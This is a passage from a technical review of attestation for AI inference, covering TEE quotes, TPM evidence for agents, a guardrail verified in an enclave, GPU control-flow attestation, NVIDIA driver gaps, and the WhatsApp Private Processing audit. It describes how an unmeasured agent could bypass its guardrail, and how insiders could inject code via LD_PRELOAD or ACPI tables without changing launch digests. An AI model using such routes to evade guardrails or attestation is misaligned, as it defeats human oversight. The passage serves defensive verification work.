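A manifest inside an attestation token is a relayed claim about what the manufacturer supplied. If the manufacturer signed it, the standard recommends including that signature even though the token's signature also covers the manifest. The recipient can then check the manufacturer's statement without relying on the device.

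The standard's example of a simple attestation token for a TEE includes a manifest that names "Acme TEE OS", version 3.1.4, and the single file it consists of. The manifest contains no hash of the code in the TEE's memory. A verifier that treated the manifest as a measurement would accept the manufacturer's description of the software as evidence that the TEE had checked it. The verifier would have to rely instead on a separate claim in the example, which states that the device started with software the manufacturer authorised.

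The four possible measurement results are useful for a similar reason. An attacker who cannot make a comparison succeed may be able to stop it from running, so a cautious verifier rejects "not run" and "absent" as well as "failure".

Even with the labels, the verifier still needs to know which component made a measurement, because any process on the device can make one, including a weak operating system that has examined itself. Measurement results can come from the device or from the verifier. The verifier may also forward some of the device's claims to the relying party without checking them, acting as another relay. Lundblade and colleagues leave it to the relying party to find out what the verifier checked.

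For the server in the example, the hash X belongs under measurements. The standard has no claim for the amount of text a model generates, so a profile would have to define one and should specify whether the inference server counted the tokens or the TEE counted them as they passed.

### Binding application data into a quote

A launch measurement contains no information about an individual response. To connect the two, TEEs and TPMs let software add a small amount of its own data to the quote before the hardware signs it. On Linux, a program in a confidential VM can supply up to 64 bytes. The Linux kernel documentation (2023) advises including a nonce, but adds that the kernel "does not place any restrictions on the content".

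A long response does not fit in 64 bytes, but its hash does. If n is the nonce, x the request and r the response, the program can supply

d = H(n ‖ x ‖ r),

with a marker or a length before each part so that nobody can move text from the request to the response without changing d. The quote then contains d next to m, the measurement of the software. A verifier that has n, x and r computes d again and compares it with the value in the quote.

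If they match, the verifier knows that software in an environment with measurement m submitted this exact request and response after the nonce was created. Changing one character of either would change d. The hardware has not checked that r was an answer to x, or that any model was involved, so it would also sign the hash of a response that someone wrote by hand.

The binding is a claim that the TEE relays, and the verifier can conclude more from it only because the measurement m identifies the program that made it. Suppose the program's source code shows that it requests a quote only for a response it has just received from the model, and that nothing else in the TEE can request one. A quote with the right m and d is then evidence that the model produced r.

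*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) applies this technique to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending messages or calling other software. An action evidence package is a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and the outcome. The agent's own software writes every field, so the record can be well formed even if the operator has secretly swapped the model.

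Sokolov therefore combined a hash of the outcome with a fresh nonce and had a TPM include them in a signed quote. One of the TPM's registers contained a digest representing the model. The experiment had four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct state and fresh nonce | Accepted |
| Different digest in the model's register | Mismatch with the reference value |
| Old quote in response to a new nonce | Rejected as stale |
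| False outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

The results show that the checks work together, but they are not evidence about real hardware or a real model, because the TPM was emulated in software, the agent's record was synthetic, and the digest was a placeholder rather than a hash of any weights. Sokolov states all of these limits and calls the experiment a feasibility demonstration.

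Sokolov also argues that the combined evidence would let a reviewer trace an output to an attested platform without taking the operator's word for any step. That would require evidence, which the experiment did not include, that the outcome came from the agent's software and that this software got it from the measured model. The register can show that the machine measured a certain model, and the quote can show that some program submitted a certain outcome. But a TPM signs whatever data an authorised caller submits, and Thomas and colleagues found with their email filter that it is hard to ensure only one program can be that caller.

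Language models usually choose each token at random from the likely candidates, so the same request can lead to different responses. The binding still works, because it fixes the outcome that the software submitted. But, as Sokolov points out, nobody can check that outcome just by running the model again. To make such a check possible, the operator would have to record the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator when generation began. Even that would work only on an identical numerical set-up, because parallel processors can add the same numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the results differ slightly.

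### A guardrail that observes an agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines measurement with observation. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs and outputs for problems such as dangerous content. A developer who offers an agent as an online service can claim to use a well-known open-source guardrail, but users cannot see whether it runs. The developer may also want to keep the agent's instructions secret.

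Jin and colleagues put the guardrail inside a wrapper program and ran the wrapper in an AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's TEE. The process has four steps:

1. The TEE measures the wrapper, including the guardrail and its configuration.
2. The developer loads the private agent, which the TEE does not measure.
3. The wrapper provides the agent's only configured connection to a language model, intercepts the inputs, tool calls and outputs on it, and applies the guardrail.
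4. The wrapper requests an attestation containing the hash of the user's request and the agent's response.

The wrapper's source code is public, so a user can calculate its expected measurement, compare it with the one in the attestation and check the hash of the conversation. The user learns that the response passed through the named guardrail without learning anything about the agent's instructions.

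The team simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a byte of the attestation (100 trials) and the response shown to the user (100 trials). Verification detected every change. These tests confirm that the cryptographic checks work, but none included an agent attacking the wrapper from inside.

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that can use tools and talk to people on messaging platforms. Running in the TEE increased latency as follows:

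| Task | In the TEE | Outside the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Response in the safety test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Response in the factuality test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

The percentages are rough because times varied widely within each task. Producing an attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that could run the agent. The difference is mainly because the enclave has to keep the whole guardrail environment in memory. The ratio would be lower for a service that already needed a large machine.

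The largest technical weakness is that the agent is not measured. If it can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, and the attestation would still contain the wrapper's correct measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load instructions but no executable code.

The language models also ran outside the enclave. Every call went to an outside service, including the calls to Llama Guard 3, the model that judged whether content was safe. The attestation can therefore show that the wrapper requested a safety verdict and acted on the response. The wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but it can only relay the service's claim about which model ran.

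In one version of the system, the agent decides when to request an attestation, and the hash covers only the response, so the attestation does not prove which question the user asked. In the paper's example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency and receives an attested "No" with an explanation. Someone could present a short attested "Yes" as the answer to a different question.

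The guardrail also makes mistakes. Llama Guard 3 found only 54% of the unsafe examples, and a malicious developer can study the public guardrail and craft responses that pass it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof that an agent is safe.

### Compromise after loading

The strongest arrangements so far depend on a program continuing to do what its code was written to do. An attacker can make it do something else without changing the code. When a program calls a function, it stores the address where it should continue afterwards. If a bug lets the attacker overwrite that address, the program can end up running pieces of its own code in an order nobody intended. Hashing the code again would not reveal this, because the instructions haven't changed.

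Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes. The verifier prepares a graph of the permitted moves from one block of code to the next, and the machine sends a trace of the moves that occurred. A move in the trace that is missing from the graph indicates an attack or a fault.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, mostly at NVIDIA) extends the method to programs that run partly on a GPU. A GPU "kernel" is a piece of code that the CPU sends to the GPU to run, and is unrelated to the operating system's kernel. WarpGuard records the path on the CPU, the path on the GPU, and each launch of a GPU kernel. The launch record contains a hash of the kernel, the number and grouping of its threads, and the place in the CPU program that launched it. This record matters because an attacker could replace one approved kernel with another that also has an approved hash and follows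 a permitted path.

A GPU may run thousands of threads at once, too many to record separately. NVIDIA GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, called warps. The active threads in a warp all follow the same instructions, so one thread records the path for the others. If the warp splits at a branch, one thread in each part records that part's path.

The team tested WarpGuard with a known attack that overwrites a return address on the GPU. The attack made a kernel run a function that added 10 to a value instead of the correct function, which would have added 1. All the code belonged to the original program, but the jump to the wrong function was not in the graph, and the verifier detected it. The team also explains why the verifier would detect substituted kernels and manipulated launch settings, but reports no experiment for either.

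WarpGuard slows a program more when it records more detail. On eight image-processing models, recording only entries into functions slowed the work by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, and recording every block of code slowed it by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Most of the overhead across the benchmarks came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Some CPUs have tracing hardware that adds less than 5% overhead, but Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no publicly available equivalent on NVIDIA GPUs. They ran the tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and similar devices with 8 GB of memory. They expect the software to work on servers too, but the results do not show how much it would slow a large language model there.

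WarpGuard addresses attacks on the application, so it assumes that the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's GPU software are trustworthy. A verifier that suspects the operator of changing those components cannot rely on the trace. The prototype also collects CPU traces without verifying them, and a person has to compare the launch records with the permitted launches.

The GPU also keeps its part of the trace in memory that the kernel under attack can write to. An attacker who takes over a kernel could erase the evidence before the CPU collects it. Collecting the trace more often leaves less time for this but does not prevent it, so the condition that a program cannot alter its record is not fully met. In addition, the prototype identifies kernels with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash function that is not designed to stop an attacker from constructing a second kernel with the same hash.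 A secure hash function could replace it.

The design by Lindenmeier and colleagues excludes attacks that inject new code into GPU memory and attacks that change data inside the GPU but not the path of execution. Their prepared graphs also cannot cover kernels that frameworks such as PyTorch generate at runtime.

A control-flow trace leaves out data, so it would not verify either the hash or the token count in the server's claim. Two sets of weights for the same model design can run through the same kernels in the same order, so the trace would not distinguish X from a modified version. The token count is a number in memory, and an attacker might be able to alter it without changing the program's control flow. The trace would still make some ways of taking over the inference server easier to detect.

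### Uses of a relayed claim

A TEE's signature on a relayed claim can still prevent the operator from changing the claim later without being detected. Suppose the TEE signs the inference server's statement that it ran X and produced 1.2 million tokens, and the verifier keeps the quote. If the operator later says the figure was 900,000, the verifier can prove that the server reported 1.2 million.

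The quote can contain a hash of the server's detailed log, so the operator can keep the log itself private until there is a dispute. Only the original log will match the hash. For something as short as a token count, the operator should add a long random value before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash every plausible number until one matched.

The same method works for a series of records. If L₀ is a fixed starting value and eᵢ is the i-th record, the server computes

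Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

and asks the TEE to sign the latest value each day. Once the verifier has a later value, the operator cannot remove or change an earlier record without breaking the chain. This does not stop the operator from leaving out a record in the first place, or from keeping two chains and showing them to different people. Verifiers can detect the second trick by comparing the values they received.

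A fixed statement is most useful when other evidence appears later, because the operator has to choose a figure before knowing which customer invoices, electricity bills or employee accounts the verifier will see. If the invoices add up to 3 million tokens but the signed figure is 1.2 million, the mismatch is evidence that the server's report was false, even though the TEE could not check the figure when it signed the report.

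## What can an NVIDIA GPU attest about its driver?

An NVIDIA GPU can attest the firmware running on its own chip, including firmware that the driver delivered. It cannot attest the driver itself, because the driver runs in the confidential VM's private memory, which the GPU cannot read and so cannot measure. The results of a GPU attestation do include a driver version and several checks with "driver" in their names. The security-level rule would allow the GPU to sign claims about the driver if it could measure it, because the GPU keeps its keys in silicon and the driver is ordinary software in an operating system.

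NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its confidential mode works. Much of the public detail about the Hopper generation comes from Gu and colleagues, who compared the traffic they intercepted with NVIDIA's patents and the open-source parts of its driver.

### From a fused secret to a signing key

A Hopper GPU has several small control processors, separate from the cores that do the model's arithmetic. Three of them matter for attestation:

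- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks the firmware that follows.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and carries out the driver's requests.
- SEC2, a security processor, checks and decrypts data and commands from the VM.

Read-only code in the FSP authenticates the FSP's firmware, and a separate security chip also checks it on boards that have one. The driver then puts two pieces of GSP firmware, a small loader and a larger resource manager, in memory that the operator can access. The FSP verifies NVIDIA's signature on the loader before running it, and the loader verifies the resource manager. A compromised driver can therefore withhold the firmware, but it cannot make the GPU accept firmware that NVIDIA has not signed.

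NVIDIA fixes the GPU's identity key during manufacturing, but the GPU derives its attestation key at start-up from a fused secret s and the measurements m of certain firmware:

k = f(s, m).

If that firmware changes, so does the attestation key. *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of attestation results, says the verifier checks that the firmware identifier in the attestation key's certificate matches the one in the report. This links the key to the firmware as well as to the chip.

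It is unclear which control processor produces the report. Gu and colleagues found that an NVIDIA conference talk named the FSP, while the company's patents named SEC2. The difference matters little to a verifier, who has to trust both processors.

### The session between driver and GPU

Before the resource manager starts, the driver and the GSP set up an encrypted session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. They agree on a master secret and derive separate keys from it for different purposes and directions of data transfer. On an H100, Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys: six for the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the eight copy engines that move large amounts of data. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Greek security company CENSUS, also reports 44 keys in use.

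These keys protect data moving between the VM's private memory and a protected region of the GPU's memory, neither of which the operator can read. The GPU cannot fetch data directly from the VM's private memory, so software in the VM encrypts the data and copies it to a staging buffer in ordinary memory that both sides can access. The GPU copies the encrypted data from there and decrypts it in its protected region. Results return the same way.

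The operator can read the staging buffer but sees only encrypted data. But the driver has the session keys, and the part that works directly with applications handles weights and prompts before they are encrypted. The session therefore protects data from everything outside the VM, but not from the driver.

### The report and its reference manifests

To attest the GPU, a program in the VM sends it a nonce and receives a signed report. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the graphics card.

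The verifier uses these version identifiers to download two reference integrity manifests from NVIDIA, one for the VBIOS and one for the driver. A manifest is a signed file of reference values. After checking the manifests' signatures and certificates, the verifier compares the values with the hashes in the report. NVIDIA also lists a check that the two manifests do not both supply a value for the same record.

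The verifier can be a program in the VM or NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. The service returns its results as an entity attestation token, a format standardised in RFC 9711. The outer part of the token contains the overall attestation result and the hash of a separate list of detailed results. The detailed results include whether the measurements and the nonce matched, whether secure boot was on and whether debugging was enabled.

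The debugging result matters because confidential mode turns off tools that could reveal what the GPU is doing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that timing individual commands required enabling the GPU's debug mode. A verifier protecting secret weights should reject a GPU in debug mode.

An old, flawed driver release still matches its own manifest, so the verifier has to set a minimum version or rely on NVIDIA to revoke the old manifest's certificate. Operators may have practical reasons to stay on an old version. For example, CENSUS found that driver version 565 crashed the VM's operating system, while NVIDIA's deployment guide specified the older version 550.

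### Where the driver entries come from

CENSUS reports that the GPU signs measurements of the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but that these measurements do not guarantee the driver's integrity. NVIDIA usually packages the GSP firmware with the driver, so a driver version also identifies a set of firmware files. The "driver manifest" therefore most likely contains the expected hashes of that firmware, not of the driver's own files.

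NVIDIA's list of claims is consistent with this interpretation but does not confirm it, because the list does not show which component measured each record. The list includes no hash of the kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel. The interpretation therefore depends on CENSUS's description of the report and on Gu and colleagues' account of how the firmware reaches the GPU.

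The verifier gets the driver's version number from two sources, the GPU's signed report and the system. The first version of NVIDIA's claims included a check that the two numbers matched. A malicious driver could pass this check by giving the system the same version number as the report.

NVIDIA's list and the two studies do not establish how the GPU gets the version number in its report. The GPU might read it from the authenticated firmware, in which case the number identifies the firmware release, but a modified driver can still deliver genuine firmware. Or the driver might supply the number during start-up, in which case the GPU reports only the value it received from the driver. Either way, a verifier should treat the number as no stronger than a relayed claim about the driver.

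| Value | Where it comes from | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the VBIOS | The GPU | Measured |
| State of the fuses | The GPU | Measured |
| Hashes of firmware shipped with the driver | The GPU, after the driver delivers the files | Measured |
| Driver version in the signed report | The firmware or the driver | At best relayed, as a claim about the driver |
| Driver version from the system | CPU-side software | Relayed, and outside the GPU's report |
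| Nonce | The verifier, by way of the driver | Relayed |
| Hash of the kernel driver | Not in the report | None |

NVIDIA's list contains no observed claim about the driver. The GPU receives the driver's side of the SPDM exchange and all the driver's later commands, so a GPU could in principle attest to some of the driver's behaviour, such as how many programs the driver launched.

### A passing report with a malicious driver

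Suppose an attacker modifies the driver in a confidential VM but leaves the GPU firmware that comes with it unchanged. The GPU authenticates the firmware, derives its usual attestation key and signs a report with the correct hashes. All the measurements match NVIDIA's manifests, so the GPU passes attestation.

The result accurately shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware signed the report after the verifier created the nonce. However, the modified driver took part in the key exchange and can pass the session keys to someone outside the VM. CENSUS warns that such a driver could interfere with the session's setup or encryption. This warning is an inference from what the report leaves out, and CENSUS did not build a malicious driver to test it.

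Running NVIDIA's verifier inside the VM would not solve the problem, because it would run on the same operating system as the driver, and an attacker who controls the kernel could change its results. Such an attacker could not tamper with the remote service, but that service appraises the same report and has no more information about the driver.

As a further safeguard, the GPU does not run work until software in the VM switches it to a "ready" state. This lets an honest VM check the GPU before sending it anything secret, but in a compromised VM, the attacker's software could make the switch without checking. CENSUS adds that the attestation report does not record the ready state.

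The *Benchmarking* paper describes a stronger safeguard, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. That conflicts with the sequence Gu and colleagues reconstructed, in which the driver and GPU agree on the master secret before the resource manager starts and before anyone requests an attestation report. Their account is more persuasive on this point because they traced the start-up process, whereas the *Benchmarking* paper measured neither attestation nor start-up.

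The verifier therefore needs the CPU's measurement of the confidential VM to check the driver. The CPU's TEE can record the VM's starting software before an attacker in the VM can alter the record. That software can in turn check the driver when it loads. CENSUS suggests Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files as the system uses them, or dm-verity, which detects changes to a read-only disk image. The GPU firmware is also a file in the VM's image, so the same checks can cover it before it reaches the GPU.

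CENSUS's own test shows that a GPU report can depend on the CPU's evidence. A remote client attested a server program in the VM. The program then chose a nonce, requested the GPU's report and returned the result to the client. Because the client had not chosen the nonce, it had to rely on the CPU's evidence about the server program for assurance that the GPU's report was fresh.

Even when the driver is sound, the GPU's report is necessary because the CPU cannot inspect the firmware inside the GPU. Without the report, a sound driver could send secrets to a tampered GPU. The report protects a trustworthy VM from an untrustworthy GPU, but it does not help if the VM is untrustworthy.

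### Weaknesses in Hopper's protections

A genuine driver can also leave information exposed. Gu and colleagues tested what an operator could learn or change from outside a VM running NVIDIA's own software. Their server had two AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100 GPUs. They assigned one GPU to a confidential VM and examined driver versions 550.54.15 and 570.86.15.

They identified six paths for data between the VM and the GPU:

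| Path | Finding |
|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | The contents are encrypted, but an operator can read most of the metadata and change some of it |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The contents are encrypted, but timing may reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory errors | The contents are encrypted, but the operator can see when the GPU logs an error |
| Management of memory shared by the CPU and GPU | Most of the control data is protected, but the queue that sets up the secure channels is exposed |
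| Erasing of GPU memory | The commands are signed but readable, and the completion signals are unprotected |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs | Unknown, because the relevant software is closed |

The timing result came from 4,394 transfers during the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An operator who can time the requests might therefore distinguish large transfers from small ones.

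None of these findings exposed weights or prompts. Most leaked information about GPU activity, such as the type of command or whether the GPU was erasing memory. Commands in the exposed set-up queue are signed, so SEC2 should reject any that an attacker alters. The larger uncertainty is about CUDA, which carries the weights, the prompts and the code that processes them. The team saw CUDA obtain session keys and call encryption functions, but could not confirm that it encrypted everything it should.

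The team also scanned the 16 MB range of addresses through which a host normally reads the GPU's control registers. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) with it on. NVIDIA says such exceptions exist because some registers have to remain available for managing the GPU. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the exceptions are harmless, because the company has not published what most registers do.

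Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the exposed metadata and making the timing of transfers less informative. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. They also saw one improvement in the newer driver version, which uses dedicated keys for erasing memory instead of reusing another key as the older version did. They do not attribute this change to their work.

CENSUS examined the wider system that a cloud customer has to trust, using early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. It found that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended. Most of its concerns were about components that customers could not check themselves. CENSUS could reproduce the measurement of Google's VM firmware with Google's tool, but the firmware's source code was not available. Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module and confirm its hash, but CENSUS did rebuild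 from source the Intel program that signs TDX quotes.

CENSUS also points out that Intel's certification service can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key. Intel could therefore, in principle, sign a false quote that would pass verification. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but the possibility shows that attestation depends on trusting the manufacturer.

Neither study includes a response from NVIDIA. CENSUS sent its first version to Google and Intel for comment.

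### Changes in Blackwell

The clearest change in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, is that it encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs. Large models often need several GPUs, but Hopper's early software allowed only one confidential GPU per VM. A later mode allowed more, but Gu and colleagues explain that, for performance reasons, it encrypted only PCIe traffic, not NVLink traffic. An operator who could tap the NVLink connections or switches might therefore read or alter data in transit.

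*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured how much Blackwell's confidential mode reduced performance on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. In well-configured tests that mainly generated text, throughput fell by about 1.5% with four GPUs and 3% with eight. Training performance on eight GPUs fell by 10% to 13%, which the paper attributes entirely to encrypted communication between the GPUs. With poor configurations, the loss was 30% to 40%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a loss of 4% to 8% on H100s, but it used different models and software, so the difference between the two papers' results can't be attributed to the newer chip alone.

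The connection between the VM and the GPU has changed less. A planned feature called Trusted I/O would let an approved GPU access the VM's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link, without staging buffers. According to the driver 590 release notes cited by Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell both still used these buffers. In the B200 tests, published in June 2026, the buffers were still in use with driver 595. Some of Hopper's metadata leaks could therefore also affect Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues tested only the H100.

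Trusted I/O would not automatically let the GPU attest its driver either. Even if the GPU could read the driver's memory, it would probably rely on the VM's kernel to locate the driver's code, and a compromised kernel could direct it to a clean copy.

It is less certain whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. The *Benchmarking* paper states that data stays encrypted there, but its detailed list of what confidential mode encrypts includes PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink, not GPU memory. The paper did not audit any security property. It found that GPU computation ran at almost full speed, which is consistent with either no memory encryption or very efficient encryption.

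Wang, Huang and colleagues list the Hopper-generation H100 among the designs without memory encryption in *SoK*, their 2026 survey of 51 accelerator TEE designs. They consider the physical threat minimal because the H100's memory is stacked inside the same package as the processor, where it is hard to reach. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe the memory. A verifier worried that an operator could do this in a laboratory should assume that Blackwell has the same limitation unless NVIDIA's specifications show otherwise.

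### Designs that leave the driver untrusted

NVIDIA's approach requires a trusted driver, but some other accelerator designs avoid this. Wang and colleagues sort their 51 designs by where the main control over protection sits:

| Type | Location of the control | Designs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Privileged software or firmware on the CPU side | 16 | Honeycomb, for AMD GPUs |
| Accelerator | The accelerator, or security hardware attached to it | 31 | NVIDIA H100; Graphcore's ITX |
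| Mixed | Both sides | 4 | Intel TDX Connect, AMD SEV-TIO, Arm RME-DA |

TDX Connect and SEV-TIO are the CPU side of Trusted I/O. In both, a security manager on the CPU communicates with one on the accelerator over a protected channel.

A design's category does not determine whether its driver must be trusted. The H100 is an accelerator-type design, but its driver runs inside the confidential VM and can access the session keys. According to Wang and colleagues, 23 of the designs protect the driver with a CPU TEE, 19 use a CPU TEE for the workload but leave the driver outside, and nine don't rely on a CPU TEE for either.

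A driver can work from outside the trusted computing base because much of its job, such as reserving memory and scheduling transfers, can be done while the weights and prompts remain encrypted. If the accelerator or another trusted component checks the driver's requests, a malicious driver may be able to stop the work but not read the secrets. The verifier then doesn't need an attestation of the driver, and the trusted computing base is smaller.

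Excluding the driver from the trusted software makes it more important to authenticate the accelerator's firmware. Wang and colleagues describe an attack on designs with an unprotected driver, in which malicious firmware on the accelerator could steal or alter data that the TEE was meant to protect.

Few accelerators can provide that evidence. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 44 devices researchers had used in these designs, including 18 other NVIDIA products, had no support for attestation. Only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had an accelerator with complete attestation. AMD plans to add an open-source root of trust to future GPUs.

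Running the model on a CPU avoids the GPU driver. Chrapek and colleagues ran versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters inside Intel TEEs. Throughput was usually less than 10% lower than on the same CPUs without protection. But the 70-billion-parameter version did not fit in the memory attached to one processor, and on two processors it took longer than the team's target of 200 milliseconds per word. This option therefore suits smaller models. With TDX, the verifier still has to trust the VM's whole operating system.

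## What can be attested about the operating system and the inference server?

A confidential VM can attest the software it started with, from its firmware up to the inference server, if every layer checks the next before running it. The GPU's report covers none of this software, so a verifier depends on evidence from the CPU. That evidence tends to be weaker for higher layers. The processor itself hashes the firmware, but a claim about the model's weights may come from an ordinary program several layers above the firmware.

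### From the firmware to the weights

Meta, for example, attempts the whole chain in Private Processing, a service for WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them. When a user asks an AI model to summarise some messages, the phone sends them to a confidential VM on Meta's servers. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how the phone checks this VM, which uses AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

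The chain starts in a security processor inside the AMD chip, which hashes each page of the VM's initial memory as the operator loads it. If pᵢ is the i-th page and aᵢ records its address and type, the running digest is

Dᵢ = H(Dᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(pᵢ) ‖ aᵢ).

The final value, the launch digest, depends on every page and its position. The security processor includes it in the signed report, and software in the VM cannot change it.

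The initial memory typically holds the VM's firmware and the expected hashes of the kernel, the kernel's command line, and the initrd, a temporary file system with the first programs the kernel runs. The command line is a string of options, and a single option can switch off a protection or start a different program. The operator's software supplies all three items, and the firmware rejects any whose hash doesn't match.

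The initrd checks the main file system against another expected hash. The main file system contains a package loader for the container, which bundles the inference server with the libraries it needs. The loader copies the container from a folder shared with the operator's machine, then hashes and checks the copy, so the operator can't swap the container after the check. Meta loads the container only once, at start-up, so installing another version requires a restart.

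Embedded hashes like these enforce a known value. A verifier who recognises the launch digest and knows what the firmware does can infer which kernel started. Registers only record what happened, and the verifier has to judge whether it is acceptable. Intel TDX has four runtime registers that software in the VM can extend. The verifier also needs a log of what went into them, because a final hash doesn't list its components. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so designers embed hashes, add data to the report or use a virtual TPM.

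Meta embeds hashes for the base system and adds data to the report for the parts that the VM loads separately. A program called the attestation agent lists the container, the model and the system prompts, and the VM submits a hash of this list to be included in the report. The hardware only relays the hash, so trust in the list depends on the earlier checks that identified the agent.

| Layer | What computes or checks the hash | Where the verifier finds it | Common omissions |
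|---|---|---|---|
| Initial memory and firmware | The CPU's security processor, or the TDX module | Launch measurement | Hardware descriptions that the hypervisor supplies later |
| Kernel, initrd and command line | The firmware | Launch measurement through embedded hashes, runtime registers or a virtual TPM | Command-line options |
| Main file system | The initrd | Expected hash inside the initrd or command line | Files that arrive after the check |
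| Container and inference server | A package loader | Expected hash, runtime register or data added to the report | Plug-ins, and code that the server builds or downloads when it starts |
| Configuration | The loader or the server | Same places as the container | Environment variables, feature flags and remote settings |
| Weights | The loader or the server | Usually data added to the report | File names, adapters and conversions after hashing |

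### Provider software inside the boundary

Operating systems can already record measurements in a TPM. But a physical TPM serves the whole machine, and the operator controls it, so cloud providers give each VM a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the chip. How far a verifier can trust the virtual TPM depends on where it runs.

If the virtual TPM runs in the operator's hypervisor, the operator can make it report any measurements. Even if the guest has full hardware isolation, a module that the operator controls would be signing claims about the guest, which the security-level rule forbids.

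The virtual TPM can instead run inside the confidential VM, in a layer beneath the guest's operating system called a paravisor. On SEV-SNP, the paravisor takes the most powerful privilege level and the guest takes a weaker one. The evidence then builds up in four steps:

1. The security processor hashes the paravisor as part of the initial memory.
2. The paravisor creates a signing key for the virtual TPM and obtains a hardware report that contains the hash of the public key.
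3. The guest's firmware and kernel record their measurements in the virtual TPM as they start.
4. The virtual TPM signs these measurements together with the verifier's nonce.

The operator's hypervisor can no longer forge the guest's measurements, but the paravisor can, and it can usually read the guest's memory as well. Forging a claim about the kernel is therefore no harder than breaking the paravisor.

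On a public cloud, the provider often writes the paravisor, as Microsoft does for its confidential VMs on Azure. A customer who chose a confidential VM to avoid trusting the provider's software has to trust some of it anyway. The hardware measures the paravisor, but the hash is of little use if nobody outside the company can examine the code. CENSUS found the same limitation in Google's VM firmware. Open-source paravisors such as COCONUT-SVSM avoid this problem if the customer can choose which one to run.

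Amazon's Nitro Enclaves depend on the provider even more, because programs in an enclave get their attestations from Amazon's hypervisor. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, therefore lists theft of the hypervisor's private key among the risks. An attacker with that key could forge an attestation for any software.

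### Unmeasured inputs in the WhatsApp audit

Before Private Processing launched, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for ways Meta's own staff could defeat it. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Six consultants found them in 12 engineer-weeks, with full access to the source code and running VMs. Two of the high-severity problems let an insider run code in a VM without changing the VM's launch digest.

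One of them started with a disk image of settings and certificates that the operator's machine gave to the VM. Nothing measured or validated the image. One file on it set environment variables, named values that a program reads when it starts. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD tells a program to load an extra library before its own. An insider could put a malicious library on the disk under a file name that the VM expected, then add an LD_PRELOAD line that made a start-up service load it. The library would run with full privileges and could replace the main service with a version that leaked messages, while the phone would still receive the correct launch digest.

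Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters, all of them letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. Because slashes are not allowed, a value cannot contain a path to a file in another directory.

The other input was a set of ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest's kernel runs during start-up. The hypervisor supplies the tables after the security processor has hashed the initial memory, so they don't affect the launch digest. Hess and colleagues wrote a table for an invented device and had the hypervisor pass it to the VM. The kernel ran the table's code, which wrote a chosen value to a chosen address in the VM's memory. An attacker could use the same access to read secrets or change the kernel.

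AMD recommended measuring the tables with a virtual TPM in a paravisor. Meta instead replaced the VM's firmware with a version that contains the expected hash of the tables and checks them against it before use. The launch digest covers this hash, so Meta closed the gap without adding a paravisor to the trusted software.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) draws on these cases to recommend, as a general rule, that a TEE either measure all the data it loads or treat it as hostile. It also recommends testing what happens when a component misbehaves, because ordinary tests use only well-behaved inputs. For example, the auditors found that the VM checked the model and prompts against the public log, but its main service could start even if the check had failed. Meta then made the service depend on the result of the check.

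### Self-reported versions

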